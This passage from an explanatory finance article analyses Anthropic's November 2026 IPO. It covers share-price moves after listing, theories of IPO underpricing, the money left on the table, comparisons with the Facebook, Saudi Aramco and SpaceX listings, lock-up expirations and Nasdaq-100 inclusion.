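| November 24, low | $75.61 | $1.36 trillion | −9% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion | −1% |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | $1.65 trillion | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | +28% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $2.18 trillion | +46% |
| December 4, close | about $126 | $2.27 trillion | +52% |

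The price peaked at $115.10 on the first day and fell for most of the following week. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $83 IPO*, compares two investors at the close on November 20. The one who bought at the offer price was up 7%, while the one who bought at the first trade was down 20%. By November 24 the second investor was down more than 25%.

The shares reached their lowest price, $73.85, in the same week (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). They then rose 11% on November 27 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026) and 16% in the next session, on November 30 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

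Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives the December 3 close. For December 4, trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026) reports a gain of more than 4% to a new record, which puts the close at about $126.

### Why start low?

A company that expects strong demand may not get its full price by asking for more at the beginning. Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt (1989) gave the best-known explanation in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues*. Large investors often know something about what the shares are worth, and the bank needs to learn it from them. But investors who admit that the shares are worth a lot will have to pay a lot, so they will pretend to be less interested unless the bank makes it profitable to be honest.

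Suppose a bank thinks some shares are worth either $80 or $100, and a fund knows they are worth $100. If the fund pretends they are worth $80, the bank charges $80 but gives the fund only 4 shares because it seems reluctant to buy. The fund makes $20 on each share, or $80 in total. If the fund is honest, the bank gives it 10 shares. To make the same $80 by being honest, the fund must make $8 on each share, so the bank can charge no more than $92. The good news therefore raises the price by $12 instead of $20, and the shares rise about 9% when trading starts.

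The general condition is a_H × (V − P_H) ≥ a_L × (V − P_L). Here V is the true value of a good company's shares, P_H and P_L are the prices after strong and weak reports, and a_H and a_L are the numbers of shares the fund gets in each case. The discount can be smaller if the bank has more shares to reward honest funds. If the fund in the example could get only 8 shares, the discount would have to be $10. Anthropic set aside about a fifth of its offering for individuals, which left fewer shares to reward funds and may have required a larger discount.

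Kathleen Weiss Hanley's *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993) found the pattern this theory predicts in more than 1,400 American IPOs of the 1980s. Shares priced above the range rose about 20% on the first day, compared with about 10% for those priced within it and close to zero for those priced below it. If banks had adjusted the price fully to demand, these gains would have been about the same. Anthropic's offer price also adjusted only partly. The first close was about $23 above the range's $74 midpoint, and the offer price was $9 above it, or roughly two-fifths of the way.

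The theory also fits the low bids of early November. Less than two weeks after one prospective buyer suggested a valuation near $1 trillion, investors bought 979.5 million shares at a price that valued the company about 50% higher.

But Benveniste and Spindt explain a low offer price better than a low range. If companies routinely set their ranges low, most would price above them. In Jay Ritter's data for the 1990s, about half of American IPOs priced within their range, and the rest were split fairly evenly above and below it. So some companies set a low range as a tactic, but pricing above the range doesn't prove that Anthropic did, since demand may have been stronger than anyone expected.

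Surprise is a less convincing explanation for the second step, from the range to the offer price. Constantin notes that grey markets, where traders bet on a share price before a listing, had pointed to a first-day gain of 27%. That implied a price of about $105. The banks would have known about such prices, and they still set the offer price at $83.

### Who got the $13.9 billion?

The shares closed their first day $14.17 above the offer price, which gave buyers at that price a gain of about $13.9 billion on 979.5 million shares. Finance researchers call this "money left on the table" because the company and its selling shareholders could in principle have received it.

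Anthropic's first-day gain was enormous in dollars but not unusual as a percentage. In *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?*, Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter (2002) calculated that buyers in some 3,000 American IPOs from 1990 to 1998 made first-day gains totaling about $27 billion. Anthropic's buyers gained half that amount, before adjusting for inflation. Their 17% gain was slightly below the average of about 19% in Ritter's data since 1980. SpaceX's buyers gained 19% on $75 billion, or around $14 billion, a little more than Anthropic's.

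The $13.9 billion was a small cost to Anthropic's existing owners relative to the size of the company. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares for $79.3 billion. At $97.17 each, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 139 million fewer shares, less than 1% of the fully diluted total. It probably could not have found buyers for that many shares at that price, though.

Loughran and Ritter argue that owners tolerate selling at a discount because they compare the outcome with what they last expected. A founder who expected the midpoint of the range received $83 a share and then saw the shares close at $97, so the discount came with the news that the shares were worth more than expected. That news would be less consoling to an owner who still had August's $2 trillion figure in mind.

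The buyers' gain also depends on when it is measured. They were up $27.9 billion at the first trade, down about $1 billion at the close on November 24, and up about $42 billion by December 4. Researchers use the first-day close because it is the first price everybody could trade at, not because it is the correct one.

### SpaceX, Saudi Aramco and Facebook

Three earlier giants show how little the first days can reveal.

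| IPO | Pricing | First trade | First close | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, May 2012 | Range raised from $28–35 to $34–38, sold at $38 | +11% | +1% | −29% after 11 trading days |
| Saudi Aramco, December 2019 | Range 30–32 riyals, sold at 32 | +10% | +10% | About +10% at the end of December |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | Sold at $135 | +11% | +19% | Probably below the offer price by August |
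| Anthropic, November 2026 | Range $70–78, sold at $83 | +34% | +17% | About +52% after 11 trading days |

The IPO of the oil company Saudi Aramco is the closest precedent for the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had put that value on the company in 2016, but international investors thought it too high. Aramco's range valued it at $1.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion, and it sold the shares at the top of the range. On the second day of trading, the valuation passed $2 trillion. The sceptics could still have been right, because Aramco had sold only 1.5% of its shares, mostly to Saudi buyers. Within three months, a collapse in the oil price had pushed the shares below the offer price.

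Like Anthropic, Facebook raised its price and sold more shares than planned, and its buyers regretted it. But existing holders supplied more than half of the shares in Facebook's IPO, whereas Anthropic's founders sold about 2.4% of their own shares. Facebook had also warned during its roadshow that users were moving to phones, where it earned less, and several analysts had cut their forecasts. Its shares took more than a year to get back to the $38 offer price and later rose to many times that, so a buyer who judged the offer price by the first eleven days would have been wrong.

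SpaceX was worth $1.96 trillion at its first trade, according to Reuters. In early August, a headline in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported that the shares had dropped nearly 13% in a day, erasing $210 billion in value. By those figures, SpaceX was worth about $1.6 trillion before the drop and $1.4 trillion after it, compared with $1.77 trillion at the offer price. The comparison is rough because the headline may count the shares differently, but the decline fits the worry some investors had in November about a repeat of SpaceX's listing.

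Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Reuters the day after Anthropic's debut that large IPOs had "historically delivered modest returns in their first year". A stock can jump early and still have a modest first-year return.

### The shares that have not reached the market

The public bought about 5.4% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares, or 6.3% if the banks used their full option to buy extra shares. The seven partners in the private placement bought another 1.7%. Founders, staff, Amazon and the earlier investors hold nearly all the rest. If they sold 6% of their holdings, they would put about a billion more shares on the market, slightly more than the base offering. At the offer price, staff options and restricted stock alone were worth almost three times as much as the shares in the IPO.

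Insiders in an American IPO usually sign lock-up agreements, promising the underwriters not to sell their stock for a set period, often 180 days. A lock-up of that length, counted from November 18, would end in mid-May 2027. Many recent agreements let holders sell part of their stock sooner, for example after the company reports quarterly results.

A price based on a small part of the shares can be too high. Suppose a company has 100 shares and only 5 are on the market. The five keenest buyers think a share is worth at least $126, so that is the price. The twentieth-keenest buyer would pay $100. When the other owners offer 15 more shares, the price has to drop to $100 for all of them to sell, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

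Investors know about the coming sales, however, and can refuse to pay $126 today. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) and found that share prices fell by about 1.5% around the end of the period, a small drop but larger than one would expect if investors had fully prepared. Facebook's shares fell 6% on the day its first lock-up ended in August 2012, but rose nearly 13% in November, when holders of about 800 million more shares became free to sell.

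Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to buy about $6 billion of its stock regardless of price, according to estimates cited by Inquisitr. At the December 3 close, that is about 50 million shares, or 5% of the number sold in the base offering. The shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading when Nasdaq announced the addition. They had already gained about 8% that day, perhaps partly because traders expected the announcement.

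### Was the range too low?

If Anthropic meant the range as a cautious starting point, it worked. The company attracted investors in one of the worst weeks for AI stocks in years, then raised both the price and the number of shares. Every close through December 4 was above $78, the top of the range. Jeff Zell's remark about letting investors bid up an IPO fits these events quite well.

The case that the range was about right was stronger in the last week of November than it is now. The low of $73.85 was 15 cents below the midpoint, which supported a November 10 valuation of $1.33 trillion and made the first trade, at $111.50, look far too high. Some of the buyers at $111.50 were surely chasing a quick gain. But the shares spent very little time near the low and have since closed well above $111.50, so the first trade no longer looks like the best example of excess. The midpoint could still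 be right, but only if the market on December 4 was overvaluing the company by 70%.

The general market doesn't explain the recovery. Between November 19 and December 4 the Nasdaq Composite rose about 1%, using the closing figure in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), while Anthropic's shares gained about 30%. They set their record on December 4, the day news of OpenAI's stalled revenue pulled other AI stocks down. Some investors may have concluded that OpenAI's customers were moving to Anthropic. Others may have been buying ahead of the index funds, and their purchases wouldn't be evidence of how the business was doing.

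Eleven days of trading are too few to choose between these explanations, and the price is still too volatile to establish what Anthropic is worth. On December 4, the shares touched $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, 17 minutes after the market opened, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). With 18 billion shares, that drop cut Anthropic's valuation by about $175 billion, slightly more than it had lost between election day and the filing of the range.

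Investors were willing to pay more than Anthropic asked on November 10, both when they ordered shares at $83 and at every close since. The range was therefore a low estimate of the market price. Whether it also undervalued the business depends on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn, and on what its staff and early investors do with about 16 billion shares once they are free to sell them.
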